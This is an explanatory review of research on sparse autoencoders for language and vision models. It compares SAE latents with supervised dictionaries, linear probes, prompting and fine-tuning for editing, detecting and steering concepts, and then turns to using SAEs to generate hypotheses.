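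An SAE has no latent labelled "Mary", so the researchers selected latents in two ways. The *interpretation-agnostic* method removes latents from the original activation and adds latents from the Alice prompt's activation, choosing those that bring the result as close as possible to the real activation for the Alice prompt. The *interpretation-aware* method ranks latents by their F1 scores for "the indirect object is Mary" and "the indirect object is Alice", then swaps the highest-ranked ones. The main comparison allowed two changes, typically removing one latent and adding another, to match the supervised edit.

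An SAE could cheat by replacing almost everything. If it had one latent for each combination of attributes, a single swap would produce the right prediction without separating the indirect object from the subject. The researchers therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. For a latent with value z and direction d, this share is

(zd · r) / ‖r‖²

where r is the reconstruction without its constant term. The shares of all the active latents add up to 1, so removing a latent with a share of 0.9 overwrites most of the activation. A good edit is accurate without removing much more than the supervised edit does.

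Standard SAEs trained on the task were markedly worse than the supervised dictionary, and allowing up to six changes helped only slightly. Two newer designs, Gated and TopK SAEs, came close to the supervised dictionary, with TopK the closest. Both did better with the interpretation-agnostic method. Control SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at their random starting values during training did much worse.

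The interpretation-agnostic results show that the SAEs contain suitable latents, but not that a researcher could find them in practice, because the search uses the correct activation as its target. The interpretation-aware method is closer to how people would use an SAE, although it needs labels to rank the latents.

### Why Gated and TopK SAEs did better

Makelov and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but shrinkage is a likely one. If the L1 penalty has made the Mary latent too small, removing it leaves some information about Mary in the activation. A Gated SAE reduces this problem by calculating whether a latent is active separately from its strength and penalising only the first calculation, while a TopK SAE has no such penalty.

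The number of active latents may also have mattered. The researchers set K = 3 for the TopK SAEs in this test, which matches the three attributes. A standard SAE with a weak penalty had 20 to 30 active latents, so the information about Mary could be spread across several of them. A stronger penalty reduced this to three or four, but it would also have increased shrinkage. TopK avoids this trade-off, but the researchers used their knowledge of the task to choose K = 3, so even the SAE benefited from some supervision.

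Standard SAEs can do well on an easier task. In a test where GPT-2 Small continued sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1712 to the year 17", swapping two latents of a standard SAE trained on the task gave the intended prediction 90% of the time, compared with 38% without the edit.

### Why the training data mattered

Prompts from the task share a few templates, so most of the variation in the relevant heads' activations comes from the names and their positions. An SAE trained only on these prompts must represent the names and positions to reduce its loss much. In general text, such sentences are a small part of what an SAE has to reconstruct. The SAEs trained on general text had 8,192 latents each, only some of which were ever active on the task. Even changing 32 latents sometimes failed to edit an attribute.

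The general SAEs also differed in being larger, less tuned and all of the standard type. A separate experiment suggests that switching to TopK wouldn't have been enough. It used a small model trained on children's stories, with prompts about a child who loves a kind of animal and a sport, ending in the word "both". After a supervised edit of the animal, the model ranked the new animal above the five alternatives in 73% of prompts, close to the 77% achieved with real activations. TopK SAEs trained on the same stories as the model did not match the supervised edit, even when the researchers changed eight latents. General SAEs are the more realistic case, because researchers usually train one SAE on broad data and then use it for many tasks.

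### What the latents represented

Each supervised feature has an F1 score of 1 by definition, so Makelov and colleagues needed a harder test of interpretability. Where an attention head attends depends on the dot product of two vectors, a query and a key. If both are sums of features, the dot product is a sum of interactions between pairs of features. Most interactions were close to zero, and the earlier account had predicted most of the large ones. It had not predicted that the interaction between the query and key features for the indirect object would be negative in one name mover. This head seems to suppress attention to both names and use position to tell them apart.

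Many SAE latents also had clear descriptions, with F1 scores above 0.8. One latent, with a score of 0.95, was active when the indirect object was "Ashley". Another, with a score of 0.86, covered 23 names, more than half of them beginning with E. Someone looking for one latent per name would count the second as a failure, but could still use it in an edit.

SAEs also missed concepts that affect the model's output. The queries of the same name mover contain both the indirect object and the subject, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Across a wide range of SAE sizes and penalties, the best SAE had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 for 85% of the indirect objects, but no SAE had one for more than 22 of the 216 subjects. The supervised vectors for the subjects were slightly shorter than those for the indirect objects. When the researchers subtracted part of each indirect-object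 vector from the activations, more subjects had such a latent. This suggests that an SAE can miss a concept because another one in the same activation is stronger. The supervised averages avoid this problem because the weaker concept is labeled directly.

### Detecting, separating and approximating a concept

An F1 score combines several kinds of success that are worth keeping apart. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of examples and compare it with the region where one or more chosen latents are all active. They define three grades of success:

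- *Detection* means that the region includes every example of the concept.
- *Separation* means that it also excludes every other input in the dataset.
- *Approximation* means that the region matches the concept throughout activation space, including places where the dataset has no points, with at most a small error.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts mention dogs. A latent that is active on all 1,000 texts detects dogs, and a latent that is active on exactly those 100 separates them. But the second latent may also be active across a large part of activation space where none of the 1,000 texts fall. If a new kind of text falls there, the latent will be active whether or not the text mentions a dog, so it is a poor approximation of the concept.

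F1 measures how close a latent comes to separating texts about a concept from other texts. A latent that is active on all 100 dog texts and 50 others has an F1 of 0.8. The experiment with names used 0.8 as the threshold for a clear description.

Several latents together can separate a concept that no single latent can. Each ReLU latent has one flat boundary, so requiring several of them to be active gives a region with several flat sides, which can enclose a cluster surrounded by other clusters. The region can't have dents or holes, so it can't contain a ring of points without also containing a cluster in the middle of the ring, however many latents are added.

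In a two-dimensional test with a surrounded cluster, the best ReLU latent had an F1 of 0.41, and seven latents together reached 0.89. For TopK, F1 rose from 0.44 with one latent to 0.96 with three. Combining latents also helped on real images. On activations from the vision model DINOv3, using five ReLU latents raised F1 for pictures of tench (a kind of fish) from 0.45 to 0.77.

Adding latents can also lower the score, because each added latent may exclude true examples. Across ten image classes and five review ratings, a single TopK latent gave the best score for 12 of the 15 concepts. One TopK latent can be enough because the region where it activates already depends on competition with the other latents.

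### Matching latents to human annotations

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, also allow several latents per concept, but count the concept as present if any of them is active. This works for a concept that feature splitting has spread over several latents, but not for one that requires two latents at once, such as the paper's example of "striped belly", which has one latent for stripes and another for bellies. Accepting either latent would include striped wings and plain bellies, so Zhang and colleagues' rule would work better there.

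The matching procedure builds a group of latents one at a time. It starts with the latent that best matches the annotation, then adds the latent that best matches the examples not yet covered, and stops when another latent would no longer raise the F1 score. Suppose 100 images have an attribute. One latent is active on 50 of them and on no other images, for an F1 of 0.67. A second is active on 40 of the remaining 50 and on 10 images without the attribute. Together they are active on 90 of the 100 images, with 10 false positives, so the F1 rises to 0.9.

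The researchers trained four types of SAE on activations from two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, with between 128 and 4,096 latents. The annotations were attributes such as breast pattern in bird photographs and objects in everyday scenes. Since a larger SAE is more likely to match an annotation by chance, they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. In the main results, which are for CLIP, groups of up to three latents consistently matched the annotations better than single latents. Every SAE still scored well below linear probes trained on the same activations, which means that a few latents lacked much of the information the probes could use.

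A latent could also match a concept only because the two are correlated. A latent for one species of bird might match "spotted breast" because most birds of that species have one. To check this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a bird with a solid or spotted breast, or a street with or without an umbrella. They removed failed edits by hand.

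For each pair, they checked whether the latents that had been matched to the new attribute switched on and those matched to the old one switched off. Suppose the "spotted" latents switch on in 60% of pairs and off in 5%, while the "solid" latents switch off in 50% and never switch on. The score is then (0.60 − 0.05) + (0.50 − 0) = 1.05 out of a possible 2. When an object is removed, only the second term applies, so the maximum is 1. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero.

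Larger dictionaries often matched the annotations better but responded less well to the edits. On the bird photographs, the matching score of TopK SAEs rose with dictionary size up to 2,048 latents, while their response to edits peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, the response of TopK and BatchTopK SAEs declined beyond roughly 512 to 1,024 latents, even though matching had not worsened. The response of JumpReLU SAEs declined only at 4,096. Matryoshka SAEs were an exception and responded best at 2,048 latents, but they scored lower overall than the other types.

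One possible reason is that larger dictionaries contain more specialised latents, which depend on combinations of properties that include the annotated one. For example, changing the breast pattern may not switch off a latent that responds to a particular species. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, but it shows that choosing a dictionary size only by how well its latents match annotations can favour latents that don't change when the annotated property does.

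### Unfamiliar combinations of familiar concepts

The edited pictures are slightly outside the SAE's original data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) goes further, leaving certain combinations of concepts out of the training data and using them for testing. The activations are synthetic and contain more concepts than dimensions. Each active concept has a strength between 0 and 1, and a classifier has to predict whether the first concept's strength is above 0.5.

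A small example shows why this is hard for a linear probe. Suppose a model stores three concepts in two dimensions:

dog = (1, 0)

outdoors = (−0.5, 0.87)

French = (−0.5, −0.87)

The training texts are either about dogs outdoors, with activation (0.5, 0.87), or in French and set outdoors without a dog, with activation (−1, 0). A probe with its boundary midway between the two groups computes 1.5a₁ + 0.87a₂, which is 1.5 for the first group and −1.5 for the second. A French text about a dog has activation (0.5, −0.87) and scores 0, on the boundary, because the probe's direction contains both "dog" and "not French" and their contributions cancel.

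Better training data would help in this case, but once strengths vary, no linear probe can classify every text correctly. "Dog" at strength 0.6 with "outdoors" at 1 gives (0.1, 0.87), and "dog" at 0.6 with "French" at 1 gives (0.1, −0.87). Both should count as dogs. The point halfway between them, (0.1, 0), is "dog" at strength 0.1 with nothing else, and should not count. But a linear probe that puts two points on the same side of its boundary must put their midpoint there too.

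Sparse coding can handle these cases if the directions are known. For each activation, it searches for the code that best balances reconstruction error against an L1 penalty, using an algorithm called FISTA that takes many small steps instead of an encoder. If strengths can't be negative, the exact code with the lowest penalty for the activation (0.5, −0.87) is "dog" at 1 and "French" at 1, whether or not that combination occurred in training. An SAE's encoder is faster because it computes a code in a single step, but it learned that step from the combinations in its training data.

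When Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave FISTA the true dictionary, a classifier trained on its codes was right about 97% of the time on the unseen combinations, with 50 to 10,000 concepts, so the activations contained the information. When the method also had to learn the dictionary, its accuracy was 92% with up to about 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With more concepts, the learned dictionary deteriorated. At 10,000, its codes had a correlation of about 0.3 with the true strengths, and the method was less accurate than the probe. Classifiers trained on SAE latents had no consistent advantage over probes on raw activations at any size.

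With 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, 1,000 training examples were enough to raise the correlation of one method's per-input codes from about 0.5 to 0.98. But classifiers that used SAE latents performed worse than the linear probe no matter how many examples the SAE was trained on.

The main fault was in the SAEs' dictionaries. When the researchers kept an SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with FISTA, the codes hardly improved, because many of the dictionary's directions were wrong. Choi and colleagues found the same for SAEs with poor dictionaries.

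Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on eight text-classification datasets, using activations from two language models. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers, taken from the corrected version of the paper.

| What the classifier uses | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw activations | 92.21 | 95.62 |
| SAE latents | 92.21 | 94.63 |
| Per-input codes with a learned dictionary | 92.38 | 95.79 |

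Per-input coding beat the SAE on all eight datasets with Gemma and beat raw activations on six. Its average lead over raw activations was only 0.17 points for both models, which for Pythia is about as large as the uncertainty in the probe's score. The results show that per-input coding is practical with 16,384 directions. But none of these datasets holds out combinations of concepts for testing, so the only evidence that per-input coding does better on unseen combinations comes from synthetic data.

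### Human concepts and the model's own

All these comparisons face the objection that an SAE may fail to match a human concept because the network doesn't use that concept. The SAE might even have found what the network uses instead.

Makelov and colleagues answer this by taking their attributes from earlier causal experiments on the same heads, and by checking that the supervised dictionary controls the model before judging SAEs against it. Their search also accepts any latents that produce the right edit, whatever those latents represent. But the researchers still decide which edits count, so an SAE that separated some other property used in the computation would get no credit for it in the control test. Their approach also takes a lot of work for each task and has so far covered only tasks built from templates.

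The objection doesn't apply to synthetic data, because the true concepts are known, but real activations may not resemble the synthetic ones. Klotz and colleagues define interpretability as agreement with human concepts, so a mismatch is a failure by definition. That is reasonable if the aim is to find features people can recognise, but a low score then doesn't measure how well the SAE describes CLIP. The scores also depend on the quality and detail of the annotations.

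Zhang and colleagues treat the inputs that activate a latent as a concept and measure how far it is from the human concept. They tested 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on the first letters of tokens. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that was active on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it. The tokens that activated the latent approximately matched the tokens beginning with the letter in only 5% of cases.

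Most of the latents were too broad in a consistent way. The "b" latent was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and across latents the extra tokens often had the letter in second place. "The letter near the start" is a better description than "the first letter", but it isn't exact either. One written rule for the "b" latent scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 over the whole vocabulary was 0.55. A researcher who tested the rule only on the smaller sample would have thought it described the latent well.

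These mismatches could mean that Gemma groups tokens in a way that English has no word for. They could also come from SAE training, which rewards reconstructing activations with few latents. A broad latent may do that well even if later layers don't use the same grouping.

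## Which works better for detecting or steering a named concept?

A latent that matches a concept imperfectly can still help detect it, but a linear probe on the raw activations may be enough. If someone can name and label the concept in advance, an SAE is worth using only if it works better than simpler methods, or as well with less effort.

### What a code can and can't add

An SAE computes its code z from the activation a and nothing else. If a doesn't settle whether a text mentions a dog, z can't settle it either. Information theory calls this the *data processing inequality*:

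I(c; z) ≤ I(c; a)

Here c is the concept, and I(c; z) is how much knowing z reduces uncertainty about c. In practice the code usually loses some information. If an SAE has no latent for a weak signal, two texts that differ only in that signal can get the same code, and no classifier that uses only the code can tell them apart.

The inequality applies to the best possible classifier, however, and a linear probe may do worse. Suppose a concept is present whenever a one-dimensional activation a is above 1 or below −1. No single threshold on a separates the two classes. But an SAE could have the latents ReLU(a − 1) and ReLU(−a − 1), whose sum is positive exactly when the concept is present. These latents contain no more information about the concept than a does, but a linear classifier can use them to detect it.

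A sparse code could also help when labels are scarce. With 20 labelled texts and thousands of numbers in each activation, some linear probe will fit almost any labelling, even a random one, so a perfect fit is weak evidence that the probe will work on new texts. Suppose instead that the researcher considers only single latents from an SAE with 16,384 of them, and that ten of the texts have the concept and ten don't. An unrelated latent that is active on a share p of all texts matches all 20 labels with probability p¹⁰(1 − p)¹⁰, which is at most about one in a million. The expected number of unrelated latents that match is therefore at most 1/64, so a latent that matches is probably related to the concept. This only works if the SAE has a latent for the concept, and the matching latent may instead represent another concept that often occurs with it.

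### A test on 113 classification tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for this advantage in 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence implies another, or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B, recorded the last token's activation at one layer, and encoded it with SAEs from Google's public Gemma Scope collection.

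Each SAE probe was a logistic regression trained on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five kinds of classifier trained on the raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and small neural networks. The metric for all of them was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

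The researchers simulated someone who could use any of these methods by choosing the classifier with the best AUC on validation data for each task and measuring its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with only the baselines and once with the SAE probes added. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks when available, and adding the SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. An extra option can lower test AUC because a classifier sometimes scores best on validation data by luck.

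The researchers had expected SAEs to do better in harder conditions. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, and separately varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. The selection procedure now chose SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, but the average did not improve meaningfully at any setting. They also flipped up to half of the labels at random. Since this corrupted the validation data too, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again found no improvement from the SAE.

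In eight further tasks, the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance by being in another language, and SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. In the task of detecting the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts and 0.64 on French translations. The SAE had learned a feature for the English words, which did not respond to the French phrase at all.

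A more encouraging result came from CoLA, a dataset of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical, some of them incorrectly. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on the original labels and tested them against the votes. Where the labels and votes disagreed, a single latent was more accurate than a 128-latent probe, which was more accurate than logistic regression. A single latent has little freedom to fit labeling errors. But all three had about the same accuracy overall, so the single latent must have done worse where the labels and votes agreed.

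### How a stronger baseline removed a gain

Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. Their probes used each latent's maximum over the tokens in a text, which helps when the evidence could be anywhere in it. Their baseline used the maximum of each raw activation coordinate in the same way. Kantamneni and colleagues argue that this is a poor baseline because a single coordinate is unlikely to mean anything. A concept's direction combines many coordinates, and their maxima may come from different tokens.

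On 60 of their datasets, SAE probes that used maxima beat the last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for last-token SAE probes. The researchers then gave the baselines a better way to combine tokens:

score = w₁(v·a₁) + w₂(v·a₂) + …

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations of successive tokens. The learned vector v determines what the probe detects, and a second learned vector, q, determines how much weight each token gets. The weights w are the softmax of the products q·a₁, q·a₂ and so on, so they are positive and sum to 1. With this baseline included, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. More than half of their apparent wins had come from comparing SAE probes that used the whole text with a baseline that used only the last token.

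Other positive results may have the same weakness, but Lamsiyah and colleagues caution against assuming so. Gallifant and colleagues found that SAE classifiers beat last-token baselines on Gemma models, but their study also differed from this one in its data, choice of latents and classifiers.

Better SAEs had not closed the gap either. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs, from the original ReLU SAE to Matryoshka SAEs, and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. Their follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, calls the results "substantially more negative" than those they had first posted, and warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

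### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar test on a safety-relevant task, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to comply. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for something innocuous, such as a word count. The final test used datasets, jailbreaks and innocuous requests that were absent from training. The researchers expected a probe on a few latents to generalise better than one on raw activations because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns.

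A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B's activations generalized better to unfamiliar prompts than the SAE latents did. Its AUC was 1.0 in training and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent could not fit even the training data. About 20 latents together could fit it, and they did well on new prompts of the familiar kinds but noticeably worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

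The team also trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions to test directly for lost information. These probes scored only 0.002 AUC lower than probes on the original activations for familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. So the SAEs had discarded some information that a linear probe could use.

Smith and colleagues don't know why the sparse probes failed. The dictionary may lack some of the necessary concepts. It may represent accidental patterns just as well as the real signal, in which case sparsity wouldn't favor the signal. Or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly. The comparison somewhat understates the SAEs' usefulness, because the team had used SAE latents to find and remove formatting differences that the linear probe might otherwise have learned.

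### AxBench: detection and steering together

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering on 500 concepts at each of four layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 training texts that contained it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 that didn't. The detection test also included texts that use a related word in another sense. If the concept was river banks, for example, the text might be about a bank that lends money.

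For steering, the model answered ten instructions per concept while each method pushed it towards the concept at 14 different strengths. A language model then gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read as fluent text (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. An answer with a zero for any mark scores 0, so a method gets no credit for making the model repeat the word "bank" over and over. The researchers chose the best strength using half of the instructions and computed the score on the other half.

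The table gives averages over the four layers. The detection scores are AUCs, and the steering scores run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
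| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

LoRA trains a small addition to the model's weights, and LoReFT trains a small edit to its activations. ReFT-r1, which the paper introduces, uses labels to learn one direction for both detecting and steering a concept, so it is much like a concept slot added to a model after training.

Most of the SAEs' trouble with detection came from choosing latents by their automatic descriptions. Using the labelled texts to choose the latent instead raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. The researchers note that the descriptions tend to mention particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. The high score for word counts shows that many of these concepts can be detected from vocabulary alone, so the benchmark is a weak test of detecting subtler ones.

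Poor latent descriptions can't explain the SAEs' steering results, because choosing latents with labels made steering slightly worse. Still, the SAEs did only modestly worse than difference in means, which won on 58.7% of concepts, counting ties as half a win. Both methods were far behind prompting.

### Why a good detector can steer badly

The linear probe was among the best detectors and one of the worst methods for steering. A small example shows how this can happen. Let c be 1 if a text has the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and let n be unrelated noise that affects two coordinates equally:

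a = (c + n, n)

Suppose the first coordinate is the concept's value c plus noise, and the second is the same noise. The best detector subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which leaves exactly c, so its direction is (1, −1). But the concept changes only the first coordinate, so the direction for steering is (1, 0). Steering along (1, −1) would also lower the second coordinate. With enough data, the difference in means is (1, 0), which is right for steering but doesn't cancel the noise when used as a detector.

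An SAE has separate vectors for the two jobs, since the encoder detects a latent and the decoder direction edits the activation. Researchers usually describe and choose latents by the texts that activate them, which depends on the encoder. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that this selects the wrong latents. They distinguish input features, which track patterns in the text the model is reading, from output features, which change what it writes in a way people can understand. To find output features, they compute an *output score* without using any labels:

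1. Project the latent's decoder direction onto the vocabulary, and list the 20 tokens it promotes most.
2. Run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", with the latent turned up strongly.
3. Among the 20 tokens, take the one that ranks highest in the model's predictions, and multiply its probability p by 1 − r/V, where r is its rank and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.
4. Subtract the same quantity for the unedited model, which is usually close to zero.

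One latent that responds to the word "primary" had an output score of 0.000005. Turning it up made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent that promotes "hair" had an output score of 0.81, and turning it up made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. High output scores were mostly in later layers, and latents rarely acted as both input and output features.

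Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B without the latents whose output scores were below 0.1. At layer 20, the average steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546, close to LoRA's 0.602 and ReFT-r1's 0.630. At layer 31, it rose from 0.387 to 0.470, which is above ReFT-r1 (0.401) but below LoRA (0.580). Prompting still scored much higher, at about 1.07 at both layers.

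These gains should be discounted somewhat. Even before the filtering, the SAEs scored well above the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues reported for the same layers, perhaps because the two teams set the steering strength differently. Each AxBench concept also comes from one latent, so removing a latent seems to remove its concept from the SAEs' average, while the other methods' averages still include it.

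Using more latents at once does not reliably improve steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compares several ways of ranking latents, and adding more of the top-ranked ones did not steadily improve steering under any of them. Beyond some point, latents with little effect or the wrong effect outweighed the useful ones.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labels to select latents instead. They took posts from eleven forums on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users add tags such as "baseball", and looked for latents that were active on a large share of the tokens in posts with a given tag. They kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. With these latents, SAE steering of Gemma 2 9B scored about as high on several forums as LoRA did on AxBench. Prompting still scored higher, and it also did better with the simpler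 tags than with AxBench's descriptions.

This seems to conflict with AxBench, where choosing latents by labels did not improve steering. The results probably differ because Wu and colleagues needed a latent for every concept on a fixed list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the concepts that had good latents. Jørgensen and Hansen's result shows that some latents steer well, but it doesn't help someone whose concept has no such latent. They also found that output scores made only a modest difference, so their success may be mostly due to a close enough match between latent and tag.

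### Controlling the output language

Language is a good test for steering because software can check which language the answer is in. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) uses 70 questions in 32 languages to test how well a method makes a model answer in a chosen language, whatever the language of the question. The score, out of 100, is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language and a language model's rating of the answers' relevance. On Llama 3.1 8B, difference in means on the raw activations scored 84.5. A method that edits language-specific neurons scored 80.1, written instructions about 67, linear probes 48.6, and difference in means on SAE latents 42.3.

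The two difference-in-means methods are closer relatives than the gap suggests. Since an SAE's reconstruction is â = Dz + c, averaging over the texts in each language gives

mean(â, target) − mean(â, source) = D(mean(z, target) − mean(z, source))

The right-hand side is the direction that the SAE method adds to the activation, apart from its length. It is the difference in means, computed on reconstructions instead of activations. The two directions differ only if the SAE's reconstruction errors differ on average between the languages. That is plausible for languages that were rare in the SAE's training data, as the paper suggests. The SAE method's scores varied widely. It scored 85.4 for Chinese but only 10.0 for Japanese, on which the raw method scored 84.6.

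The experiment doesn't establish that lost information caused the whole gap, however. The raw method edited layer 20 and the SAE method layer 25, and SAEs were available for only five layers. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the result favours one complete procedure over another without isolating the SAE as the cause. The paper lists a strength of 5 for both methods, although its text names 15 as the best for the SAE. Even equal strengths aren't equivalent, because the raw method scales its vector in activation space, while the SAE method scales before decoding. For example, if an SAE change of strength 5 is spread equally over two latents with unit-length directions, the resulting push has length 6.3 when the directions' cosine similarity is 0.6 and 3.2 when it is −0.6.

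The ranking also depends on the model. On Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, written instructions scored about 90 and difference in means scored 83.1. No SAEs were available for it. Both of the 2026 steering comparisons, *CLaS-Bench* and the Stack Exchange study, used models from 2024, so the ranking may differ for current models.

### Google DeepMind's decision and the question of cost

After the harmful-intent results, Smith and colleagues made research on SAEs a lower priority. They write that their own experiment would not have justified this on its own, but other teams had found similar results for classification, steering and unlearning (making a model lose a piece of knowledge or an ability). They argue that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat simple baselines. They still expect SAEs to help explore unexplained behaviour, where nobody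 knows in advance which concept to label. Nanda (2025), in a talk that December titled *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, described the team's wider move from trying to understand models completely towards methods it can test on measurable tasks.

The negative record has exceptions. Karvonen and colleagues found that, when labelled data were scarce, switching off SAE latents worked better than the baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). Smith and colleagues consider this task rather niche and its concept easy for an SAE to capture. They also list unlearning in image-generating diffusion models among a few "signs of life".

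For named concepts, Wu and colleagues found supervised methods cheaper than SAEs, even though one SAE serves many concepts and needs no new labels for each. A generated training example cost them less than $0.00006, so 144 examples for each of 16,000 concepts would cost under $140, and adding a concept later doesn't require retraining the others. An SAE is expensive to train, but Google has already trained and published SAEs for Gemma 2, and researchers can look up descriptions of their latents on the website Neuronpedia. Trying a latent first is nearly free for such a model, although the AxBench results suggest checking its description against some labelled texts before relying on it.

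## What can unsupervised features reveal that nobody labelled?

A researcher has to choose a concept, such as French, before she can train a probe for it. Often she doesn't know which concept to look for, as when she wants to find out what makes people click on a headline. An SAE can give her a list of candidate concepts.

### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

Peng and colleagues argue that this difference explains much of the conflicting evidence about SAEs. Simple baselines usually win at detection and steering, where someone specifies the concept in advance, for example to check whether a text mentions dogs or to make a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. In the studies with positive results, researchers use SAEs to find out which concepts are relevant, such as those that predict clicks or those a model represents while it adds two numbers.

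In this usage, a concept is "unknown" if the researcher can't specify beforehand that it answers her question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, she may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks.

They argue that SAEs suit such questions because a dictionary reduces an endless range of possible concepts to a list that a researcher can rank by any criterion. Errors in the latents also do less damage here than in detection. If a dog latent misses a third of the texts about dogs, a detector built on it misses them too, but a researcher who only needed the suggestion "mentions a dog" can relabel the texts for that concept and stop using the latent.

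Peng and colleagues also describe a comparison of two versions of the language model OLMo 2, in which SAE latents showed that the larger version was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts. In another example, latents showed that human raters in a training dataset often preferred toxic answers. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may also become useful for known concepts, and that some researchers may consider known concepts more important.

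### Generating hypotheses from text

One of their two main examples is a method called HypotheSAEs, which the same five researchers had developed earlier. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, start with a collection of texts and an outcome for each, such as the political party of the speaker. The method has three steps, followed by a test:

1. *Train.* An existing embedding model turns each text into a vector of 1,536 numbers, and a TopK SAE learns to rebuild these vectors. The outcomes play no part in this step.
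2. *Select.* A regression predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. The researchers adjust the penalty until exactly 20 latents remain.
3. *Name.* GPT-4o reads ten texts on which a latent is strongly active and ten on which it is weakly active, and suggests a concept that distinguishes them. The researchers repeat this three times and keep the name that best predicts whether the latent is strongly or weakly active on 200 sample texts.
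4. *Test.* GPT-4o mini marks which held-out texts contain each named concept. A new regression predicts the outcome from all 20 concepts together, and a concept counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0025, which is 0.05 divided by 20.

For a numerical outcome y, the regression in step 2 minimises

average of (y − w·z)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

where z is a text's code and w holds the weights. For outcomes with two values, it uses the corresponding loss for classification.

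The test needs new data because the SAE produces so many candidates. The SAE for congressional speeches had 4,096 latents. If none of them were related to party, about 205 would still have a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

The test also has to allow for imperfect names. Let the *separation* of a concept be the difference between the average outcome of texts that have it and texts that don't, ignoring the sign, and define the separation of a latent in the same way. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Movva and colleagues prove that

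|separation of the name − separation of the latent| ≤ (1 − m)/q

Here m is the smaller of the precision and recall with which the name predicts when the latent is active, and q is the smaller of the share of texts without the concept and the share on which the latent is inactive. Suppose the concept appears in 10% of texts, the latent is active on 10%, and precision and recall are both 0.9. The bound is then 0.1/0.9 = 0.11, so if the latent has a separation of 0.15, the name's separation is only guaranteed to be at least 0.04. Nearly all the significant concepts for headlines had separations between 0.09 and 0.16, so a good name for a predictive latent may not give a useful hypothesis.

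### Headlines and speeches

The headlines come from Upworthy, a website that randomly assigned visitors different headlines for the same article. The task is to predict which of two headlines got more clicks per view. The speeches come from the United States Congress of 2005 to 2007, and the task is to predict whether the speaker was Republican or Democrat.

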